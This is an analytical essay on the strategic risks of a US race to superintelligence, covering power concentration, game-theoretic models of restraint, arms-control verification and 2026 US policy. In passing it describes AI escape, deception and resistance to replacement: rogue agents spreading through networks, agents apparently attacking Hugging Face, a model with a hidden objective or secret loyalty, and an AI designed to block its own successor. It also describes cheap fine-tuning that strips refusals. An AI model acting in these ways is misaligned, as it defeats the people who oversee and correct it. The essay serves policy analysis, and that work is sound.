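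The constitutional tradition guards against abuse of power mainly by dividing it, so that anyone who abuses it suffers for it. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, draws on the Greek historian Polybius, who thought Rome was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others. This works only if each branch can hurt the others. A legislature with only a right to ask questions cannot check an executive that has a superintelligence, even if power is formally divided between them.

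A government could try to divide control of the system. One body could hold the model weights and another the data centres, and the system could require approval from both, and perhaps from a court, before it carried out certain orders. This seems technically possible, but it would slow down decisions, and a state that feared losing the race by a few weeks would be tempted to postpone these safeguards. A sufficiently capable superintelligence might also be able to deceive or persuade the people whose approval it needed.

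An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and American democracy has survived this concentration of force for decades. But an obedient superintelligence could help a president arrest a judge, read a journalist's email or replace a striking civil servant, which nuclear weapons can't do. The nuclear precedent is therefore good evidence that a decisive weapon doesn't always end democracy, but much weaker evidence that democracy would survive an obedient superintelligence.

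Deudney and Singh's doubt about the republican tradition is hard to answer if superintelligence really has no practical limits. For anything weaker, the tradition seems more useful than they fear. But a state would have to divide control before the system is finished, because it could not count on being able to do so afterwards.

### One project or several

A "Manhattan Project" for AI would probably merge the leading American projects into one. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) tentatively guess that this would be bad because it would increase the risk of power concentration, though they find the overall balance very uncertain. A single project would give spies fewer places to break into, and it would end the race among Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. If it made the United States faster, the wider lead might ease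 the pressure to race, or China might speed up in response.

Several projects can watch one another. If one company's model had a hidden loyalty, another company's AI might help to find it, and a usurper would face opponents with comparable systems. But more projects also mean more people who could attempt a takeover. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given project's leader would try, and that an attempt would have an 80% chance of success if there were only one project. The total risk would then be 4%. With three projects, there is a 14% chance that at least one leader would try. If the other two projects reduced the chance of success to 20%, the total risk would be about 3%.

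The numbers are invented, and the result isn't robust. Three projects stop being safer than one if the chance of success rises above about 28%. That could easily happen if one project pulled far ahead in an intelligence explosion, since the other two could then do little to check it. Having several projects reduces the danger mainly when they are close together, but close competition makes each of them less careful about control.

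A government can get some of the benefit of having several AI projects without changing the number of projects. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that a government buy the AI for its critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model wouldn't give anyone control of the army, the police and the communications network at once. They also want developers to share their best systems with several parts of government, so that Congress and the courts don't have to oversee a superintelligence with much weaker tools.

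### Whether the argument applies to China

Katzke and Futerman direct this part of their argument at the United States, because people who want America to win usually say they want to save democracy. China has no liberal democracy to lose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that an authoritarian system "pays no domestic price" for concentrating power, and concludes that a democracy shouldn't try to compete at centralisation.

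Many powerful people in an authoritarian state would also lose from this concentration of power. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. A dictator's colleagues are often the only people who can restrain him, and he needs generals and officials as much as any other ruler does. If AI replaced China's generals and officials, they would lose their remaining influence over the top leader. The leader would also have to worry about whoever ran the superintelligence project.

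Chinese elites have their own reason to fear a superintelligence under one person's command, and this could make some of them more willing to accept limits. But saying so would be dangerous, and the top leader might be attracted to the same prospect. If one person did gain that command, ordinary Chinese citizens would lose the hope that the regime will one day weaken or a better leader will follow. Both countries face this danger, but the United States has more to lose.

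An advocate of racing could reply that this is a reason to want the United States to win, because a country with courts and elections has at least some chance of restraining whoever commands a superintelligence. This reply has force if one of the two rival states is certain to build it. But even by this argument, the race offers only a chance of saving democracy, and that chance depends on precautions that racing makes harder.

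### Building systems that refuse

Katzke and Futerman compare a superintelligence to a soldier, who should refuse an illegal order. They want it to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. If this worked, it could restore the check that automation removes, and perhaps strengthen it, since an AI, unlike a soldier, has no family that someone could threaten.

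At least one developer is already trying to make its models refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that people who seized power this way have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic says the constitution covers its mainstream models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A military model might well be one of the exceptions.

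Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model, for less than $200. Teaching a model to refuse therefore constrains its users much more than its owner. To constrain the owner, someone else would have to control who can change the model and be able to check which version is running.

Buying models from several companies protects a country only if each company controls something that the others can't simply take over. Suppose three companies' models each have a 90% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of one another. If a takeover needed all three because they ran different critical systems, the chance that none refused would be 0.1%. But if the government needed only one model and could choose among them, the chance of finding one that would comply would be 27%.

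If an AI is meant to refuse unlawful orders, somebody has to decide what is lawful. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. An AI that followed a similar rule would refuse to drag legislators out of a parliament. But gradual overreach consists mostly of orders whose legality lawyers can argue about, such as an order to send troops into a city whose mayor doesn't want them. An executive order that President Trump signed in February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. An AI that followed that rule would refuse a president's order only if the president himself thought it illegal.

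Courts would be more independent judges, but they usually act after the event and can take months. Leaving the decision to the developer would make a private company the judge of an elected government. A sensible compromise might be for the AI to refuse in plain cases and ask a court or another independent body about doubtful ones before acting. A legislature would have to create such a body, and the state would have to be willing to wait for its answer.

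A system that will disobey its operators on principle also creates a safety risk, because it could disobey them by mistake and might be harder to correct. Developers could address this by letting the system decline to act but never resist being shut down or retrained. That makes it safer for a legitimate operator, but it also lets a usurper replace it with a more obedient version. The AI's design alone can't solve this problem, because it can't guarantee that the right people will be in charge.

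### Who controls frontier AI in the United States

Private companies still run the leading American laboratories, and the government influences them mostly as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its subsequent dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how independent these companies are.

Anthropic's terms ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wrote that the government had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act,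 a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. He called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that its product was essential.

When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

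Both sides had serious arguments about who should hold power. The department objected to a private company deciding what an elected government may lawfully do with a product it has bought. Anthropic pointed out that the law hasn't kept pace with AI, because the government can buy detailed records about Americans without a warrant and AI can now combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic was able to refuse, and a court gave it some protection. But within hours of the deadline, OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said had similar limits. One company's refusal does little to limit the government if another will supply a comparable model, and in a real emergency the government might also use the Defense Production Act.

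On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had already ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the name doesn't imply that anyone has built ASI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and the announcement didn't specify what authority the group would have. The article lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

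STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The group will also look at how the government could respond better to AI incidents with its existing powers and, according to Clayton, at what Congress could do. This describes a coordinating committee and does not suggest that the government is about to take over the laboratories. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is the argument for racing.

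The group's structure still matters because it gives the leading role to the head of the intelligence agencies and includes no one from Congress or the courts. Leicht's *Locked Down* accepts that AI poses real security risks but warns that treating it as a security matter could leave frontier AI under the control of the intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He would divide responsibility between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. If a real race began, the government would probably build on whatever arrangement it already had.

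Outside audits could provide one of these divisions. California's main law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law covers disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack and explicitly excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Its protection for whistleblowers might help expose a takeover, though the law wasn't written to stop one.

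Auditors would need deep access to a model to find a hidden loyalty. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Auditors would also have to test for the loyalty itself. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that six companies have voluntarily agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, but a model with a secret loyalty to its designer would pass that test.

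## How the obstacles combine

A racing state has to get past every obstacle, because doing well at one doesn't make up for failing at another. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence is no use to a country if a rival destroys the data centres before the country can run it. Katzke and Futerman call war, loss of control and power concentration "three successive barriers". The state must also keep its lead.

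The obstacles are "successive" mainly in a logical sense, since a state has to worry about controlling a superintelligence only if it builds one. In time, they overlap. A rival can sabotage the project for years before it succeeds, and the people who might later seize power take up their jobs at the start.

### Multiplying the chances

The chance of a good outcome is a product of four probabilities:

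P(good outcome) = P(lead kept) × P(no crippling attack) × P(control kept) × P(power checked)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the state having got past the earlier obstacles. If the state has an 80% chance at each step, its chance of getting past all four is 0.8 to the power of 4, or about 41%. At 95% a step, the overall chance is about 81%, so even a state that handles each obstacle very well fails almost one time in five. For a 90% chance overall, it needs more than 97% at every step. The overall chance also can't exceed the chance at the weakest step, so if the state has a 30% chance of keeping control, no amount of security or diplomacy can raise the total above 30%.

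*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a longer list of conditions for an American national project. The United States would also have to stop powerful AI from spreading to others and turn its technical superiority into stable international control. The last condition adds a separate obstacle, because a state with superintelligence can still face rivals building their own. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. If each step has an 80% chance of success, adding a fifth step lowers the overall chance from 41% to 33%.

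The team also compares four strategies and rates only the national project as high risk for loss of control, war and a harmful regime becoming permanent. These ratings are the team's own judgement, and it favours a worldwide halt to frontier AI.

Adding steps can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. Stopping powerful AI from spreading is largely part of keeping the lead, so a critic who lists both may count the same danger twice. If a step with an 80% chance is split into two equal parts, each part should get about 89%, but it is easy to give each part 80% again, a mistake known as the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The online essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that slight underestimates over many steps produce a tiny final number, even though each estimate looks reasonable by itself. Ten steps with a true chance of 95% each have about a 60% chance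 overall, but someone who puts each at 85% will get about 20%. Critics can make the reverse mistake if they list ten possible disasters, slightly exaggerate the chance of each, and conclude that at least one is almost certain.

In a 1974 passage that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. They start from the chance of a single step and don't lower it enough. So if advisers each tell a president that their own part of the project will probably succeed, the president may be far too confident about the whole.

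The obstacles aren't independent, either. Suppose a state is equally likely to be well run, with a 95% chance of getting past each obstacle, or badly run, with a 65% chance. The average for each obstacle is still 80%, but the chance of getting past all four is about 50%, because a well-run state would probably get past all of them. Multiplying the averages gives only 41%.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney combines three estimates about mutual sabotage. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. He calls them "largely independent", though he notes that China is less likely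 to attack if it expects the Americans to escalate.

His figures also imply a 42% chance of a delay of at least six months, which could use up most or all of the current American lead. In about 17% of cases, China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, and these cases are the most likely to end in a major war.

### Fast and slow progress

Katzke and Futerman's argument about war works only if rivals have time to notice the project and attack it, while their argument about control works only if progress is so fast that there is little time for alignment. An advocate of racing could fairly object that they are combining the worst dangers of a slow scenario with those of a fast one.

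Delaney thinks that if AI improves too quickly, China may not realise what is happening until it is too late, and that if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a middle pace, of months to years, would probably give China time to respond. Katzke and Futerman also think slow progress is unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could intervene or keep up.

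The next table puts invented numbers on three speeds.

| Time from AGI to superintelligence | Avoids a crippling attack | Keeps control | Does both | Chance of a decisive advantage if it does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | 90% | 50% | 45% | 80% |
| About a year | 60% | 70% | 42% | 50% |
| Ten years | 90% | 90% | 81% | 10% |

The complaint is fair, because a critic who multiplied the worst figure from each of the first two columns (60% and 50%) would get a 30% chance of avoiding an attack and keeping control, which is lower than the true chance at any speed. But correcting this doesn't help the racing state much. It is safest when progress takes ten years, which is also when winning is least likely to give it a decisive advantage. Its chance of surviving both dangers and gaining that advantage is 36% if progress takes weeks and 8% if it takes ten years.

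Power concentration follows roughly the same pattern as loss of control. A few weeks would give Congress and the courts almost no time to act, while ten years would give them a reasonable chance to divide control of the system.

Progress could also start slowly and then accelerate. A project might spend years building enormous data centres in full view of its rivals, and then go from AGI to superintelligence in a few weeks. Rivals would have years to become frightened and plan an attack, while alignment researchers would have little time to study the systems that mattered most, because those would appear only at the end. This pattern seems at least as plausible as a steady pace, and it could make both dangers high at once. The main doubt is whether a rival would attack during the slow period, when it would have the least reason to be sure an attack was necessary.

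### Remedies that work against each other

Many of the measures a state could take against one obstacle make another worse. Secrecy, the clearest case, makes a project harder to steal from or sabotage, but also harder for legislators and judges to supervise. Katzke and Futerman think that making a superintelligence answerable to democratic institutions would take work in political philosophy, ethics and institutional design, and that a race may leave too little time and openness for it. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy hinders public debate about the dangers.

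Moving the project into a few heavily guarded sites protects the model weights but lets a single attack do more damage. Good computer security can also change how a rival attacks. Delaney observes that someone who wants mutual sabotage to keep the peace has a reason to oppose the highest level of security. If rivals can see what the project is doing and disrupt it with cyberattacks, they are less likely to resort to missiles. Someone who wants the United States to win has a reason to make the project as hard to attack as possible. Weaker security might well make a war less likely, but it would also make the weights easier to steal.

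Reassuring a rival can conflict with keeping control of the AI. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise, in the rules it trains its AI to follow, that the system will never help overthrow a foreign government. To make the promise last, the AI would also have to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. China might find this more convincing than a treaty, but the United States would have built a system that resists replacement, which is close to what people fear from a loss of control. If the rule proved flawed, the developers might not be able to correct it.

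A longer lead gives a state more time for alignment but also alarms its rivals more. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of avoiding a crippling attack and a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI, or a 63% chance of both. If a longer lead raises the chance of keeping control to 90% but lowers the chance of avoiding an attack to 70%, the combined chance is still 63%. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety work depends on an attack remaining unlikely, and Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China won't start a preventive war. Safety work can also use up the lead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it reduces capability, so a leader that pauses for fear of catastrophe can give a more reckless rival a chance to overtake it.

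A few measures avoid these conflicts. Delaney recommends research on alignment and on ways to verify agreements, whether one prefers an American victory or mutual sabotage. Better alignment methods would shorten any pause a state needed, leaving its rivals less time to catch up or attack.

### How one failure can cause another

A loss of control could start a war if the victims blamed the wrong party. RAND explored this danger in four exercises that began in spring 2025, part of the same series as its games about the American response to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes these four exercises. Each lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played the senior officials advising the president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others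 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first round, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries have suffered similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, a week later, the players learn that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

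The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They thought the United States couldn't do all of these at once, since it can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive measures.

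They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications. Many doubted that the government could do much about a rogue AI that had already spread so widely. Players in all four exercises thought cooperation with China would be vital in that case, and they suggested setting up a back channel beforehand.

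The exercises can't show how often a government would blame the wrong culprit, because RAND wrote the uncertainty into the scenario. But the problem is realistic. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, even though it could examine its own records. A foreign government would have much less evidence, and in a race it would already expect its rival to attack. If an American AI escaped and damaged China's power grid, Beijing would have good reason to doubt an American claim that the damage was an accident.

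One failure can lead to another in other ways too. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden instructions in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. Either could make the United States afraid to use the model for military purposes. A loss of control could also end a state's lead. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. And war tends to weaken domestic checks on a government. About ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment of roughly 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens.

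*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a national project prepare for several of these crises in about as much detail as the United States planned for nuclear war between 1961 and 2003. The plans would cover an emergency pause, a nuclear-armed rival's threat to attack, the theft of model weights, evidence that China was about to reach AGI, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Separate plans may not be enough, because news of Chinese progress would be hardest to ignore during an emergency pause.

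### The risk of building and the risk of abstaining

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds superintelligence because the 10% risk of losing control is smaller than the 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, warns that real officials could tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

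The example leaves out the other dangers of building. Suppose there is also a 10% risk of a ruinous war and a 5% risk of tyranny at home, each assuming that the state has escaped the dangers before it. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%. The risk of building is therefore about 23%, more than 20%, so the United States should now abstain.

| Dangers counted | Risk of building |
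|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% |
| Loss of control and war | 19% |
| Loss of control, war and tyranny | 23% |
| All of these, and a 10% chance that China still builds it first | 31% |

The result is fragile because, with these numbers, the choice changes only if the government counts tyranny as well as loss of control and war, which together come to 19%. This fits poorly with Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states care most about survival, because a state can survive the end of its democracy. The leaders who make the decision might also be the ones who would gain power, and might not see that as a danger.

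Abstaining could also lead to war, since the United States might fight to stop a Chinese project it feared. A 5% chance of such a war would raise the risk of abstaining from 20% to 24%, and the United States would then build after all. But if an agreement with China could halve the original 20%, abstaining would carry a risk of about 15%, even with the added chance of war.

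## Whether the obstacles make restraint the better choice

An agreement with China might make abstaining safer than building superintelligence, but only if both governments would rather keep the agreement than break it. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by racing whether or not its rival races, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. In a *trust dilemma*, each state prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects its rival to. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but one who sees a hare may run after it.

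A promise does not work in a prisoner's dilemma unless it is backed by penalties big enough to change what each side wants, whereas in a trust dilemma each side only has to be convinced that the other will keep its word.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman argue that the obstacles turn the race into a trust dilemma. A state that could expect to dominate the world safely would race even if its rival held back. But if it might be attacked, lose control of its AI or end up under a dictator, racing alone is worth much less, and mutual restraint may be better. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. For each state they are:

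| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

The table in their paper seems to have the 2 and the 0 swapped. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma. But they write that a state should race if its rival does, which fits only the payoffs shown here.

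Let p be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, since the state gets 10 if the rival does the same and 0 if it doesn't. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if 10p > 1 + p, that is, if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, holding back can be the better choice even if the state thinks its rival will probably race.

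That threshold looks too low, because it assumes that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a race between both states. Advocates of racing think it is far worse, since it leaves a state at its rival's mercy. If the lone abstainer gets −10 instead of 0, the state has to be 58% sure of its rival. The value of racing alone matters too:

| Value of racing alone | Trust needed if holding back alone is worth 0 | Trust needed if it is worth −10 |
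|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 58% |
| 8 | 33% | 85% |
| 12 | always races | always races |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. Even if it fully trusts the other state to hold back, it has no reason to do the same. Katzke and Futerman could defend their 0 by arguing that a race between both states would probably end in war or loss of control, so a state gains little by joining one. That defense depends on how dangerous the obstacles are, which can't be determined from the game.

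They also suggest that two governments that know each other to be rational might need little verification, because neither would have a reason to cheat. This doesn't follow, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. A rational government will race if it expects its rival to, so two governments that fully understand the dangers could still race out of fear of each other.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

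*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that allows for both games. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

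A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and a trust dilemma (also called a coordination game) if it is smaller. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The next table shows one country's payoffs for a low and a high shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
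|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

If the cost is 10, the country does better by accelerating whether or not its rival does. If the cost is 40, it should accelerate only if it expects its rival to. To hold back, it needs 60% trust in its rival, which is the gain divided by the cost (24/40). The cost would have to be nine times the gain for the required trust to fall to the 11% in Katzke and Futerman's example.

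The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing must also accept that racing would do enormous harm, while Abraham and colleagues leave the size of the harm open. Restraint also means different things in the two papers. In Katzke and Futerman's game, nobody builds superintelligence if both states hold back. In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, so restraint only means building it more carefully. A country that holds back may still come second, even if its rival holds back too.

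The RAND model also assumes that both countries suffer the full harm even if the careful one finishes first. That makes sense for a war, but less for loss of control, since a reckless project that never finishes can't produce an uncontrollable AI. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that the second country might benefit from the first one's work. If China could quickly steal or copy an American model, the benefit of finishing second (B) would be close to the benefit of finishing first (A), and neither country would gain much by hurrying.

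In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Mutual restraint can then last even with a shared cost of 10, if a country earns enough more by developing AI carefully than by accelerating alone. Accelerating alone has an advantage of 14 in the table (74 against 60). If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country has to earn only about 1.6 more per round from careful development to cancel this advantage, but at 50% it has to earn 14 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that a careful country would earn more, since the faster country would probably have better products to sell.

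When countries interact repeatedly, they can also sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but only if they can detect cheating. In Root's simplest model, however, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth, and repeating the game makes the competition worse. Sudden "wonder weapons" and the chance of a preemptive strike also worsen it. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up as AI advances. In all three models, restraint is rational only if the winner of the race still faces serious dangers.

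### Whose payoffs count

Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about their own survival, but leaders make the decision, and they may value winning above their citizens' safety. Suppose victory is worth 15 to a country, disaster 0 and mutual restraint 10. If the country has an 80% chance of getting past each of the four obstacles, its overall chance is 41%, so racing alone is worth about 6 and mutual restraint is better. A leader who expects to command the superintelligence might value victory at 30, and he wouldn't count his own unchecked power as a failure, which leaves him three obstacles and a 51% chance of success. Racing alone is then worth about 15 to him, more than mutual restraint, so he would race even if he trusted the rival completely.

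A milder version of this problem appeared in one of RAND's exercises, where Predd and colleagues found that some participants played down threats to humanity compared with the threat of falling behind China, and favoured measures to counter China. It was milder because these participants weren't hoping to become dictators.

The objection has limits, since a leader can't enjoy a victory that ends in nuclear war or leaves a machine in charge. But one leader determined to race is enough to ruin mutual restraint. If China's leaders suspect that an American president would race whatever China did, they have no reason to hold back, even if they would prefer to.

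For a country that faces serious risks at every step, mutual restraint is probably better than winning the race. Holding back alone is much harder to justify unless the country has some evidence that its rival will do the same.

### Whether either side could check

That evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a state needs to be 58% sure that its rival is holding back, but is only 40% sure. It sends inspectors who have a 70% chance of finding a secret project if there is one. If they find nothing, the state can be about 69% sure, which is enough.

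Inspections can reveal too much, however. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article that arms control is rare, even though arms are expensive, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Katzke and Futerman adopt this explanation. An inspector checking an army for a forbidden weapon may also learn what other weapons it has.

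Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that make this harder. Inspectors have to examine a technology closely if its military and civilian uses look alike, and a close examination exposes more secrets if the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is relatively easy because it has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses. AI is hard on both counts, and in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

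They propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and exclude other suppliers from valuable markets. This might work for drones or targeting software, but it would do little to stop a race to superintelligence, because a company could develop a superintelligence as a civilian product and the government could later turn it to military use.

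Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but they think a superintelligence project is an easier case. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can already detect. An unfinished superintelligence isn't part of anyone's economy or army, so inspections would expose fewer secrets. A state could protect its secrets further by training large models away from the sites where its military runs AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could catch some of what satellites miss.

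The case for restraint would be more convincing if a state were likely to build superintelligence in a separate project, as the United States built the atomic bomb. American companies sell their most capable models to the public and also use them to develop the next ones, so inspectors could mistake the last steps to superintelligence for ordinary product development. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting the size of all training runs, so that inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. But both countries would then have to give up some commercial AI, which would make restraint less attractive.

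Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms would make control harder. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit as developers needed fewer chips, and could end up covering data centres that are common and hard to find.

The other concern in the footnote is distributed training, which splits one training run among many sites. A state could divide 100,000 chips among 100 sites, each small enough to pass for an ordinary building. But every site needs staff and equipment, either of which could expose the project. If each site independently had a 2% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be about 87%. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite monitoring much more than it weakens intelligence from human sources.

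Katzke and Futerman think a lack of political will is a bigger barrier to an agreement than technology, and that fear of war might be enough to enforce one. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe could also deter cheating. But if cheating is hard to detect, a government may not know when to carry out either threat.

### Alternatives to an outright race

A state can also prepare for its rival getting ahead, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend in their "Rideout" strategy. In the trust dilemma, the resilience they want would make holding back alone less disastrous. If it raised the payoff for holding back alone from −10 to −2, with racing alone still worth 2, the trust a state needs to hold back would fall from 58% to 27%.

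The United States could start on resilience measures without waiting for China. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that many of these measures pose little or no threat to other countries. Their main drawbacks are that a state has to pay for them in advance and that an enemy can attack whatever remains unprotected. They would also be of limited use if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage. A state would then need either an agreement or a superintelligence of its own.

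Jackson (2026) makes a related case for caution in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate net benefits, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages these risks well could come out ahead of one that has better models but more disasters. This is a good argument if the advantage from AI grows gradually, but it would not persuade someone who expects the competition to end when the first country builds superintelligence.

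Joint safety research may be the easiest form of cooperation to begin. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries. But making AI safer could also make racing more tempting. In the RAND model, suppose joint research cut the shared cost from 40 to 20. Accelerating alone would still gain 24, so the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma and both countries would accelerate. Each would get 40, more than the 20 from a race at the old cost but less than the 60 from mutual restraint. The research would be very valuable if the countries were going to race anyway, but it could undermine an agreement not to race.

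Cooperation can include rewards as well as limits. Mueller thinks that rewards, such as shared technology, work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. China would then have something to lose by cheating at any point, though the United States would give up part of its lead.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2026 that countries hold an international convention on how to govern an intelligence explosion. The convention would be hard to time. Governments might not take the subject seriously before an explosion began, but once it had begun, the leading country would have less reason each week to compromise.

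### Diplomacy in 2026

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

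The incident channel resembles the one players wanted in RAND's exercises about a rogue AI. It could help the two countries avoid a war over an accident, even if they never agree on limits. But it doesn't let either side check what the other is building, which they would need to do to resolve a trust dilemma.

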